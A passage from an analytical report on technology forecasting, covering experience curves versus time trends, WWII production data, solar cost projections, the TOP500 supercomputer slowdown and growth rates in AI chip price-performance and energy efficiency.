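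Suppose log cost falls each year by a + b × g, where a is the effect of time, b is the exponent of the experience curve, and g is the yearly increase in log cumulative production. The effect of experience is then b × g. If g is constant, only the total can be estimated from the data, and no statistical method can separate the two effects.

For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate that log cost fell by 0.121 a year while log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. An experience curve with an exponent of 0.38 accounts for the whole decline, since 0.38 × 0.318 is 0.121. A pure time trend, or any mixture of the two, fits equally well. The table shows how far their forecasts diverge if g, the annual growth in log cumulative production, drops to 0.15.

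| Explanation | Yearly fall in price if growth continues | Yearly fall in price if g drops to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience only (b = 0.38) | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| Half experience, half time (b = 0.19) | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| Time only (b = 0) | 11.4% | 11.4% |

Fluctuations in annual production do little to reveal which rule is right, because adding up many years of production smooths them out. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for annual production and 0.13 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues show that the smoothing is stronger when production grows slowly. If it grows by 10% a year, only about a fifth of the fluctuation remains in cumulative production.

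Technologies whose production has stopped growing exponentially could show which rule predicts better, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) mentions some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology saturates its market, which would favour the time trend. Solar panels should soon provide a good test, since shipments hardly grew in 2025.

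### Does production lower costs?

An experience curve can predict the effect of a subsidy only if increased production causes costs to fall, but part of the correlation between production and costs exists because lower prices increase demand.

The economist William Nordhaus pressed this objection in 2014 with a simple model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out. As before, log cost falls by a each year regardless of production, and b is the true effect of experience. Demand grows at a rate d of its own accord and by a further ε per cent for each 1% fall in price. When growth is steady, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find an exponent of

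(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on a product's cost, so b is zero, but advances elsewhere cut that cost by 5% a year. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%, and demand would otherwise be flat, sales grow by about 15% a year and the estimated exponent is one-third. A researcher would then report a learning rate of 21%, close to the classic figure for aircraft, even though the true rate is zero. The formula gives the true b only if a is zero.

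Adding a time trend to the regression is the obvious remedy, but when growth is steady, the regression can't reliably separate the decline due to time from the decline due to experience. In Nordhaus's own data, adding a time trend could change the estimated effect of experience more than tenfold.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore looked for a case where something other than price drove demand, and chose American arms production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what the fighting required. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose and fell sharply, which helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. For example, Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and was far lower by the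 following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

The researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the decline in each came from a steady time trend and how much from experience. The learning rates below exclude the time trend.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
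| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: seven army procurement branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience contributed about equally to falling costs. This is probably the best available evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost. It also suggests that a subsidy would achieve only about half the cost reduction that a plain experience curve predicts. If solar panels followed the same pattern, the middle row of the earlier table would apply.

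The even split is only approximate. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the margins of error are wide. The results also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much the manufacturers had produced before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the share due to time to as much as 70%. The researchers had no data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and could also have lowered costs. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas many products that governments now want to make cheaper are redesigned repeatedly.

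### Extrapolation against experts and energy models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared trend extrapolation with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for their estimates and how sure they are of them. It checked both kinds of forecast against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Forecasts from the time trend and the experience curve had medians closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts did. Their ranges also included the actual cost much more often, because the experts were too confident. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology.

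Experts are sometimes the only source for a forecast. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from an Italian climate research centre, points out that a new technology often has no record to extrapolate. One solution is to ask experts about something they can judge more reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be tailored to customers. Researchers then look up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

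The large economic models that inform climate policy were much worse at predicting the cost of solar. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for the cost of building solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

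The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, has a similar record. Way and colleagues plotted its past projections for the cost of solar electricity, using only those that assumed the most technological progress. Even these were consistently too high.

Many of the models already contained an experience curve, but their builders had added restrictions. Some set a floor on the cost of solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Others limited how fast solar could spread, which also slowed the modelled fall in cost. Limits on spread keep a model from installing solar implausibly fast, but Way and colleagues found no empirical support for the cost floors.

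The comparison is a little unfair to the modellers, who describe their results as projections under stated assumptions rather than forecasts. They also had to work out how much solar the world would build, whereas Way and colleagues used the true figure in their experience-curve hindcasts. The better evidence for extrapolation is a 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020, which researchers made using an experience curve. Way and colleagues report that it was far more accurate than any of the agency's or the modellers' projections from that time.

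Official caution about solar seems to have persisted. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies that still find many projections too pessimistic, particularly for solar panels and batteries. Farmer and Lafond note the opposite error for American nuclear power, where forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In both cases the forecasters wrongly expected costs to depart from their past trends.

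Extrapolation has predicted quantities less well than costs. In their 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. By the end of 2025, the world had enough panels to supply roughly a tenth of its electricity, or perhaps 2% of all the energy it used. Solar will probably reach the agency's 16% decades before 2050, but the extrapolation was wrong by much more. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path, and the same caution applies to forecasts of AI chip production.

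### Which technologies were in the tests

Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Coal costs about what it did 140 years ago, and the price of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. The hindcasts cover the minority that improved, because their data came mostly from published experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish one for a product whose cost never changed.

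Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 more technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas-fired power plants. This is reasonable for a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but they tested for improvement over each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster working at the time couldn't have excluded a technology because its progress later stopped. The published errors are therefore probably somewhat smaller than those that someone choosing a promising trend today should expect.

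In reply to worries about their sample, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the findings, but it can't correct a bias that all of them share. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, before the oil shocks. Only four are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

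A forecaster with the right learning rate still has to decide what it applies to. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. A single worldwide experience curve assumes that factories in one region learn from production everywhere else and that all parts of the machine get cheaper together. Other defensible assumptions produce substantially different cost forecasts from the same learning rate. Forecasters of AI chip costs face the same problem, since they could count the production of one company's chips, all AI chips or all advanced semiconductors.

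The remaining concern is structural breaks, which are permanent changes in a trend, like the one in the growth of supercomputer speeds in the 2010s. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data. Their model has no term for breaks, but they tested its forecasts on data that contained them, so the measured errors already include their effect. It is also reassuring that forecasts improved as the window of past data grew to 16 yearly changes, because if breaks were frequent and large, old data would be misleading and short windows would work best.

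This reply holds for breaks of the size and frequency found in those 53 records. It is much weaker for a trend that is growing unusually fast or approaching a physical or financial limit. Nagy and colleagues point out that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so its rate of progress has not been constant even in the past. A forecaster can calculate how far random shocks might push the cost of a transistor in ten years, but the formula assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same.

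## The TOP500 list of supercomputers since 1993

Twice a year since June 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a test result. The speed of the leading machine almost doubled every year for 20 years. Progress then slowed, and the leader in 2026 has only 1–2% of the speed that extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted.

### What the list measures

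The project's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), write in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that the founders accepted only measured results because manufacturers of the time often quoted outlandish speeds, sometimes for computers that did not exist. The founders chose a benchmark called Linpack, mainly because far more computers had published results for it than for any other test.

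High Performance Linpack, the version in use today, solves n equations in n unknowns with 64-bit numbers. The computer's owner chooses n, and a fixed formula sets the number of operations at about (2/3) × n³. The speed is that number divided by the running time. Because the formula is fixed, an algorithm that needs fewer operations can't improve the score, so the list tracks hardware alone.

Scores are usually given in petaflops (10^15 FLOP/s) or exaflops (10^18 FLOP/s). LineShine, the Chinese machine that led both lists in 2026, scored 2.198 exaflops. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n, the number of equations, as 37,647,359. Storing their coefficients takes about 11 petabytes, most of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. Solving them takes 3.6×10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's speed.

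Linpack suits most supercomputers well, so it overstates how fast they run real programs. On a second TOP500 benchmark that depends more on memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed. But the choice of test seems to matter little for the growth rate. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the leading machines with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. Between 1993 and 2014, the leading machines' Linpack speeds grew 1.89× a year, and the prize-winning programs' speeds grew 1.85×.

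### Growth before and after the slowdowns

The table combines speeds from *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) and *Highlights* (TOP500, 2026). Strohmaier and colleagues fitted some of the growth rates, and the rest are calculated from the speeds at the start and end of each period. For the sum of all 500 machines, the later period starts at 274 petaflops in June 2014, a figure from *Tianhe 2 retains 1 position on June 2015 TOP500* (R&D World, 2015).

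| | June 1993 | June 2018 | June 2026 | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 59.7 gigaflops | 122 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 1.94× (1993–2013) | 1.38× (2013–2026) |
| Last machine | 0.42 gigaflops | 0.72 petaflops | 2.66 petaflops | 1.91× (1993–2008) | 1.55× (2008–2015), 1.29× (2015–2026) |
| Sum of all 500 | 1,170 gigaflops | 1,210 petaflops | 18,740 petaflops | 1.91× (1993–2008) | 1.42× (2014–2026) |

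The performance of the 500th-ranked supercomputer fell below its earlier trend in 2008, and the combined performance of all 500 fell below its own in 2013. Over 11 years, growth of 1.91× a year raises performance about a thousandfold, while growth of 1.55× a year raises it only about a hundredfold.

The list's total performance has still grown exponentially since 2013, doubling about every two years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds that this growth fits Moore's law exactly, whereas Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, put it below Moore's law. Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of the law. One common version is a doubling every two years, but Strohmaier and colleagues use 1.59× a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

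The list's total performance also grows unevenly. According to The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024), it rose by 57% in the year to June 2024, when many machines with new AMD and NVIDIA chips joined the list.

### Why growth slowed

Strohmaier's explanation, reported in The Next Platform (2019), starts with the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors let chipmakers raise a processor's clock speed without raising its power use. Between about 2005 and 2007, transistors became so small that leaking current made chips overheat, and clock speeds stopped rising. Chipmakers instead added more cores (processing units that work side by side), but doubling the cores usually less than doubles the speed.

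The slowdown affected the bottom of the list first. The machines there tend to belong to companies, which put off buying a new computer if it isn't much faster for the money. Government laboratories dominate the top, and their yearly budgets are fairly stable. When progress slowed, they saved for an extra year or two and bought a proportionally larger machine, which hid the slowdown until about 2013, when they could not extend the wait any further. By then, the average age of a listed machine had doubled from 7.6 months to more than 15.

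Growth did not recover when the economy did, which counts against another possible cause, the recession that began in 2007. According to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, some buyers also put off spending while they waited for the technology developed for the first exaflop machines.

However, Strohmaier and colleagues' data show that the slowdown came mostly from buyers increasing the size of their machines more slowly, rather than from slower progress in chips. Among new machines without accelerators (chips such as graphics processors that speed up calculations), Linpack speed per processor kept growing at a steady 1.45× a year, because extra cores made up for stagnant clock speeds. The number of processors per machine grew 1.29× a year until 2008 but only 1.07× a year afterwards.

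The end of Dennard scaling probably contributed by making large machines expensive to run. Feldman notes that the highest power draw of any machine on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. An owner who reaches the limit of a building's power supply has to construct a new building, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere.

### The forecast of 2013

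In June 2013, a forecaster had 20 years of data on the top-ranked machine and good reason to think the trend was reliable. The simplest method draws a line from the first top-ranked machine, at 59.7 gigaflops, to Tianhe-2, at 33.9 petaflops, and extends it for 13 years. The table compares this forecast with three alternatives. The November speeds come from Strohmaier and colleagues.

| Method | Growth per year | Projected speed | Multiple of LineShine's speed |
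|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the leaders of June 1993 and June 2013 | 1.94× | 186 exaflops in June 2026 | 85 |
| Best-fitting line through the November leaders, 1993–2013 | 1.91× | 122 exaflops in November 2026 | 55 |
| Random walk with drift from the leader of November 2013 | 1.87× | 115 exaflops in November 2026 | 52 |
| Leader of June 2013, growing at the last machine's rate since 2008 | 1.55× | 10 exaflops in June 2026 | 4.6 |

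The first three projections differ mainly because the speed of the top-ranked supercomputer doubled between June and November 1993, so a trend line that starts in November is flatter. All three projections are wrong by a factor of more than 50.

By Farmer and Lafond's error formula, chance could explain the miss. The yearly changes in the logarithm of the November leader's speed have a standard deviation of 0.49. Over 13 years, with a record of 20 changes, the forecast variance is 0.49² × (13 + 169/20), or about 5.1. The 95% range is therefore 1.3 to about 10,000 exaflops, which includes LineShine but is wide enough to include almost any machine that anyone might have imagined.

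The range is so wide because the leader's speed stays the same in some years and then jumps when a new machine takes over. Large and small changes therefore tend to alternate, and shocks partly cancel out, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that shocks to costs persist. Correcting for this narrows the range to roughly 14 to 900 exaflops. LineShine is far below that range, so the underlying rate of progress had probably changed.

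A careful forecaster could have noticed in the same dataset that the performance of the 500th-ranked system had been growing more slowly for five years. Applying that slower rate to the top-ranked system gives 10 exaflops, which is still too high but much closer to the actual figure. In June 2014, the list's editors explained that very large systems installed up to June 2013 had offset the slower growth at the bottom of the list (The Register, 2014).

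Power provides another check. At LineShine's efficiency of 52 billion operations per joule, a 186-exaflop machine would draw 3.6 gigawatts, 85 times as much as LineShine. A forecaster in 2013 didn't know how efficient chips would be in 2026, but could have asked how efficient they would need to be for a laboratory to power such a machine.

### Forecasts of the first exaflop machine

The best-known forecast from the old trend was that a machine would reach one exaflop around 2018. insideHPC's *Exascale by 2018* (2012) compared this forecast with an earlier thousandfold increase in performance, which took 11 years and ended in 1996 with the first machine to sustain a teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s). At the same rate, 87.5% a year, a machine would reach an exaflop in mid-2019. The best-fitting line through the top machines on the November lists gives the same date.

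The first exaflop machine on the list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in 2022. This was three years behind the fitted line, which had by then reached about 7 exaflops.

Horst Simon, one of the TOP500 editors, had predicted a delay in reaching an exaflop. In May 2013 he called straight-line extrapolation "wrong", according to TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. He bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 that no machine on the list would pass an exaflop by November 2019. Simon won the bet, and Lippert's centre reached 1.000 exaflops in November 2025.

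Simon's reasons were only partly right, though. He thought the recent gains in energy efficiency were a one-time result of the switch to accelerators and simpler cores, and that an exaflop would need an unaffordable amount of power. Titan, the fastest machine when he spoke, performed about 2 billion operations per joule. Frontier performs 55 billion and draws under 25 megawatts. He also offered to bet that all ten leading machines would use accelerators by 2015, but Sequoia, which has none, was still in the top ten in 2018, and LineShine has none either.

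The American government's schedule was more accurate. In December 2016 the Department of Energy planned to install its first exaflop machine in 2021 and accept it nine months later (Bio-IT World, *First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021*, 2016). Frontier roughly followed that timetable. The planners had an advantage over anyone extrapolating a trend, because they could influence the budget and the design.

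Forecasters now predict when the first zettaflop (1,000-exaflop) machine will arrive. TOP500's *Supercomputing is heading toward an existential crisis* describes a forecast, based on the trend in leading machines, that it will arrive in 2035 and use 100 megawatts. Reaching a zettaflop by then from LineShine's speed would take growth of almost 2× a year, slightly faster than before 2013. At the average growth rate since 2013, the machine would arrive in about 2045. To use only 100 megawatts, it would have to be more than 150 times as energy-efficient as the leading machines of 2026.

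### The lists of 2026

LineShine entered the list at number one in June 2026. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It is 22% faster than the previous leader, El Capitan in California, which scored 1.809 exaflops with 29.7 megawatts, but it uses 42% more power. LineShine runs entirely on ordinary processors of a Chinese design, and Dongarra's report does not identify their manufacturer.

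Between November 2025 and June 2026, the combined performance of the list rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops. One system, LineShine, supplied 2.2 of the extra 3.75 exaflops.

The top ten did not change in the November list, and only 27 machines were new, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The November 2025 list had 45 newcomers, and lists until about 2012 averaged 190. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* [The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise] (2026) reports that the list's combined performance grew by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflops and that the 500th machine now scores 2.86 petaflops. It also reports that the largest newcomer, in South Korea, reached 343 petaflops and twelfth place.

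*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new machines to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. This is plausible for the past few years, when supercomputing centres have competed with much richer buyers for the same chips. But turnover had already fallen sharply by 2015, long before the AI boom, so AI demand can explain only the latest part of the decline.

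### Why the list misses most AI hardware

To be listed, owners have to run Linpack and submit the result, and companies with large AI clusters have little reason to do so. The test occupies the whole machine, and customers can't judge AI performance from the score. Microsoft's Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s, is an exception and ranks seventh with 561 petaflops. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 100 times as many H100-equivalents, does not appear in the top ten.

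Some scientific centres also leave their machines off the list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) mentions China's national laboratories and a centre at the University of Illinois. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 but only 18 in November 2026, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) describes several Chinese machines of about an exaflop as known but unlisted. In some recent years, therefore, the top machine on the list may not have been the world's fastest, and the first exaflop machine may have been running before 2022. The unlisted machines do little to close the gap with the 2013 forecast, which predicted a machine more than 50 times as fast as LineShine.

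Even a complete list would rank AI machines inaccurately, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. TOP500 publishes a separate ranking for a mixed-precision version of the test, which does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan leads this ranking with 16.7 exaflops, and LineShine is fourth with 7.9. CHIE-4, a cluster of newer NVIDIA chips owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, rises from 21st on the main list to seventh because it runs this version 24 times as fast as ordinary Linpack, compared with 3.6 times for LineShine.

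Dongarra gives LineShine's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as about 40×10^18 operations per second, which makes it equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. LineShine is almost four times as fast as Eagle on Linpack, but only 1.4 times as large in H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 75 times as many H100-equivalents as LineShine.

A rough calculation suggests that the old trend failed mainly for the kind of machine on the list. Eagle scores 39 trillion operations per second for each of its H100s. If Colossus 2 consisted of 1.5 million H100s that could all work on one problem as efficiently, it would score about 58 exaflops, half of what the random walk from 2013 projected. The real site would probably score much less, because newer AI chips do less 64-bit work for the same 8-bit speed. Still, someone was willing to pay for a machine closer to the old trend than LineShine, although for AI rather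 than science.

### What the list implies for AI

Extrapolating from the recent lists is still a reasonable way to forecast the performance of large scientific computers. If performance grows about 1.4× a year, the top-ranked computer would reach roughly 8 exaflops in 2030, though a single machine could easily move that date by a year or two.

A forecast based on the TOP500 would greatly underestimate the growth of AI training compute. The leading supercomputer became 18 times as fast between June 2018 and June 2026. Training compute would grow nearly 100,000-fold over eight years at the 4.2× annual rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2018. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, which a measure of speed leaves out. Most of the rest comes from the number of chips, as the next table shows. It compares Strohmaier and colleagues' figures for supercomputers without accelerators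 with Epoch AI's figures for leading training runs.

| | Growth in speed per chip | Growth in number of chips | Combined growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supercomputers, until 2008 | 1.45× | 1.29× | 1.87× |
| New supercomputers, 2008 to about 2014 | 1.45× | 1.07× | 1.55× |
| Leading AI training runs, since 2018 | 1.41× | 1.69× | 2.4× |

Speed per chip grew at almost the same rate in all three cases, even though the chips, number formats and years differ. The number of chips depends on how much buyers can spend and how much power they can get. When supercomputer buyers reached those limits, the growth in their machines' speed fell almost to the rate at which chips were improving. If AI developers stopped adding chips, and chips kept improving at the same pace, the speed available for a training run would grow about 1.4× a year, much like the speed of the supercomputers on the list.

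## The price and energy efficiency of AI chips

Growth in price-performance determines how much more computing a developer can buy each year with a fixed budget, and growth in energy efficiency determines how much more it can power from a fixed grid connection. Published estimates of both growth rates vary a lot. For price-performance, they range from about 15% to almost 80% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a fourfold gain and the higher rate about a 300-fold gain.

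### Estimates since the 1940s

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, compared several long records and found that computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, over the previous 25 years. Growth over the longer run was slower and less regular. William Nordhaus found an average of 55% a year since 1940, with less than 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% from 1980. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions per second and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s.

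In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether the four-year pace had continued. It collected launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds for graphics processors from Wikipedia and found that the best value on offer now took 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold. Archived price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site, gave 12 years. Grace (2017) reported the result and called the data "a real mess". An error of a factor of three can obscure six years of slow progress, though it hardly matters in a trend that spans fifteen orders of magnitude.

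Epoch AI then assembled larger datasets. Its 2022 study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered only chips that researchers had used for notable AI models, and found that their price-performance doubled every 2.1 years.

Two estimates from 2026 are higher. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Epoch AI's current estimate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), based on 24 kinds of chip sold from 2023 to 2025, each weighted by how much buyers spent on it.

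| Hardware | Number format | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, about 1990–2015 | Mixed | 1.2 years | 78% |
| Best-value graphics processors, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit | 3.0–4.8 years | 15–26% |
| 470 graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Chips used for AI, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 39% |
| NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 31% |
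| NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years | 41% |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 1.7 years | 49% |

### Why the estimates disagree

The number format probably matters most. Since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre chips have included tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of short numbers at once. With them, an H100 handles 16-bit numbers about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers about 30 times as fast. A chart of 32-bit speed, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), leaves out most of that gain.

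A series that switches to a new number format when chips begin to support it includes the gain from the switch, but spreads that one-off jump over the whole period. The 16-bit series of Del Sozzo and colleagues does this, using 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016 because NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware then. Their 32-bit series also switches in 2020, to a format that stores only 19 bits. Growth in the 16-bit series would rise from 41% to 50% a year if they also counted NVIDIA's doubled speeds for data that are half zeros.

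Epoch AI tries to correct for differences in number length by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long then gets the same score. This works if halving the bits doubles the speed, as it usually does. But NVIDIA's GB300, the best-selling AI chip of late 2025, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is 50% higher if calculated from its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI seems to have used that speed, because with the 8-bit speed its figures would imply that the GB300 was much cheaper than the chip it replaced. With the GB300's 8-bit speed, the same fit to the same quarterly data gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

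Prices are also hard to establish, because large buyers negotiate in private. Older studies mostly rely on launch prices, which Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 chips, fills in from news coverage and price archives. For its 49% estimate, Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it used what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while the GB300 gives 2.3 times. Part of the difference is NVIDIA's profit margin, and an outside customer could not have bought a TPU at Google's cost. If Google's share of spending rose, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved. Inflation matters less. Without adjusting for it, the estimate would be 45% instead of 49%.

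Estimates of growth also depend on whether they cover all chips or only the best ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of each year's fastest NVIDIA chip grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for the whole range. But the fastest chip's price rose 23% a year, compared with 15%, so its performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly. Epoch AI's 2022 study also found slower growth among the best chips, which it defined as those with the highest performance per dollar each month. Performance per dollar for these chips doubled every 2.95 years. The same study suggested that chips used for AI seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had started to buy better ones.

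Because the record is short, the estimated growth rate also depends heavily on the years chosen. Epoch AI's quarterly series covers three years, and most of its growth came from the switch to a single generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. A longer comparison is reassuring. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year, or about 43% with the GB300 at 8 bits.

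### From the H100 to the GB300

Comparing just two chips, the H100 and the GB300, can give almost any of these rates. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 (about $32,500 in 2025 dollars) and $26,000 in 2025. A GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations, and Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $43,000. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the GB300 can read 8. The table measures growth from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2025, when Epoch AI's sales data first include the GB300.

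| What a dollar buys | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations, with the H100 at its 2025 price | 1.5× | 21% |
| Memory bandwidth, with the H100 at its 2023 price | 1.8× | 30% |
| 8-bit operations, with the H100 at its 2023 price | 1.9× | 34% |
| Operations × bits, with the H100 at its 2023 price | 2.9× | 60% |
| Operations in each chip's shortest format, with the H100 at its 2023 price | 5.8× | 118% |

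The result also depends on which dates are used. NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, and using the three years between release dates lowers the 34% in the third row to 24%.

The last row is the least useful for forecasting, because a developer gets that gain only by training or running models with 4-bit numbers, and can make that switch only once. The second-to-last row has the same problem to a lesser degree. For a developer who stays with one format, the best-supported range is a gain of roughly 30–40% a year, and switching to shorter numbers would add to that gain.

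### Operations per joule

Estimates of growth in energy efficiency differ for much the same reasons. Epoch AI found that efficiency with 32-bit numbers doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. For leading chips using 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 55% a year for NVIDIA's fastest chips, again using a series that changes number format partway through. These studies divide speed by thermal design power, the heat that a chip's cooling system must be able to remove, which only approximates the power the chip draws.

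The newest chips fall short of these rates unless they switch to a lower-precision number format. The B300, which is similar to the GB300 but made for ordinary servers, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and is rated at 1,100 watts, compared with 700 watts for the H100. Operations per joule rose from 2.8 trillion for the H100 to 4.1 trillion for the B300 in three years, or 13% a year. With 4-bit numbers, the B300 reaches 12.7 trillion operations per joule, an increase of 65% a year from the H100's 8-bit figure.

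The gain is slow because each die (a single piece of silicon) has little room to grow and is only slightly faster than before. Chipmakers print a die through a mask that limits its area to 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die already covers 814. NVIDIA got past this limit by joining two dies in each Blackwell chip. The B300, a Blackwell chip, is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits but has twice as many dies, so each die is only about 14% faster.

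The opening section estimated that power has to grow about 2.3× a year, assuming that efficiency improves 40% a year. If efficiency improved only 13% a year, power would have to grow 2.8× a year. One pair of chips is weak evidence for a new trend, but the 40% rate probably depends on developers continuing to move to number formats with fewer bits.

### Is progress faster than exponential?

Some forecasters think all these rates are too low because the rate itself keeps rising. They point to a chart, popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, of computing per dollar since 1900. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which means the doubling time has shrunk. On this view, a study of one or two decades captures only a single technology, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens until another technology replaces it. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes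 and then to transistors, and ordinary processors gave way to graphics processors.

The first half of the century fits this account, but growth has not accelerated steadily since. In the records that AI Impacts reviewed, growth was slow or even negative before the 1940s and has averaged around 50% a year since then. The rate was under 30% in the 1960s and 1970s, around 80% in the 1980s and 1990s, perhaps 20% in the 2010s, and 40–50% from 2023 to 2025. These figures come from different kinds of hardware and different measures of speed, so small differences between them mean little. Still, if growth had accelerated throughout the century, it would not have been fastest in the 1980s and 1990s.

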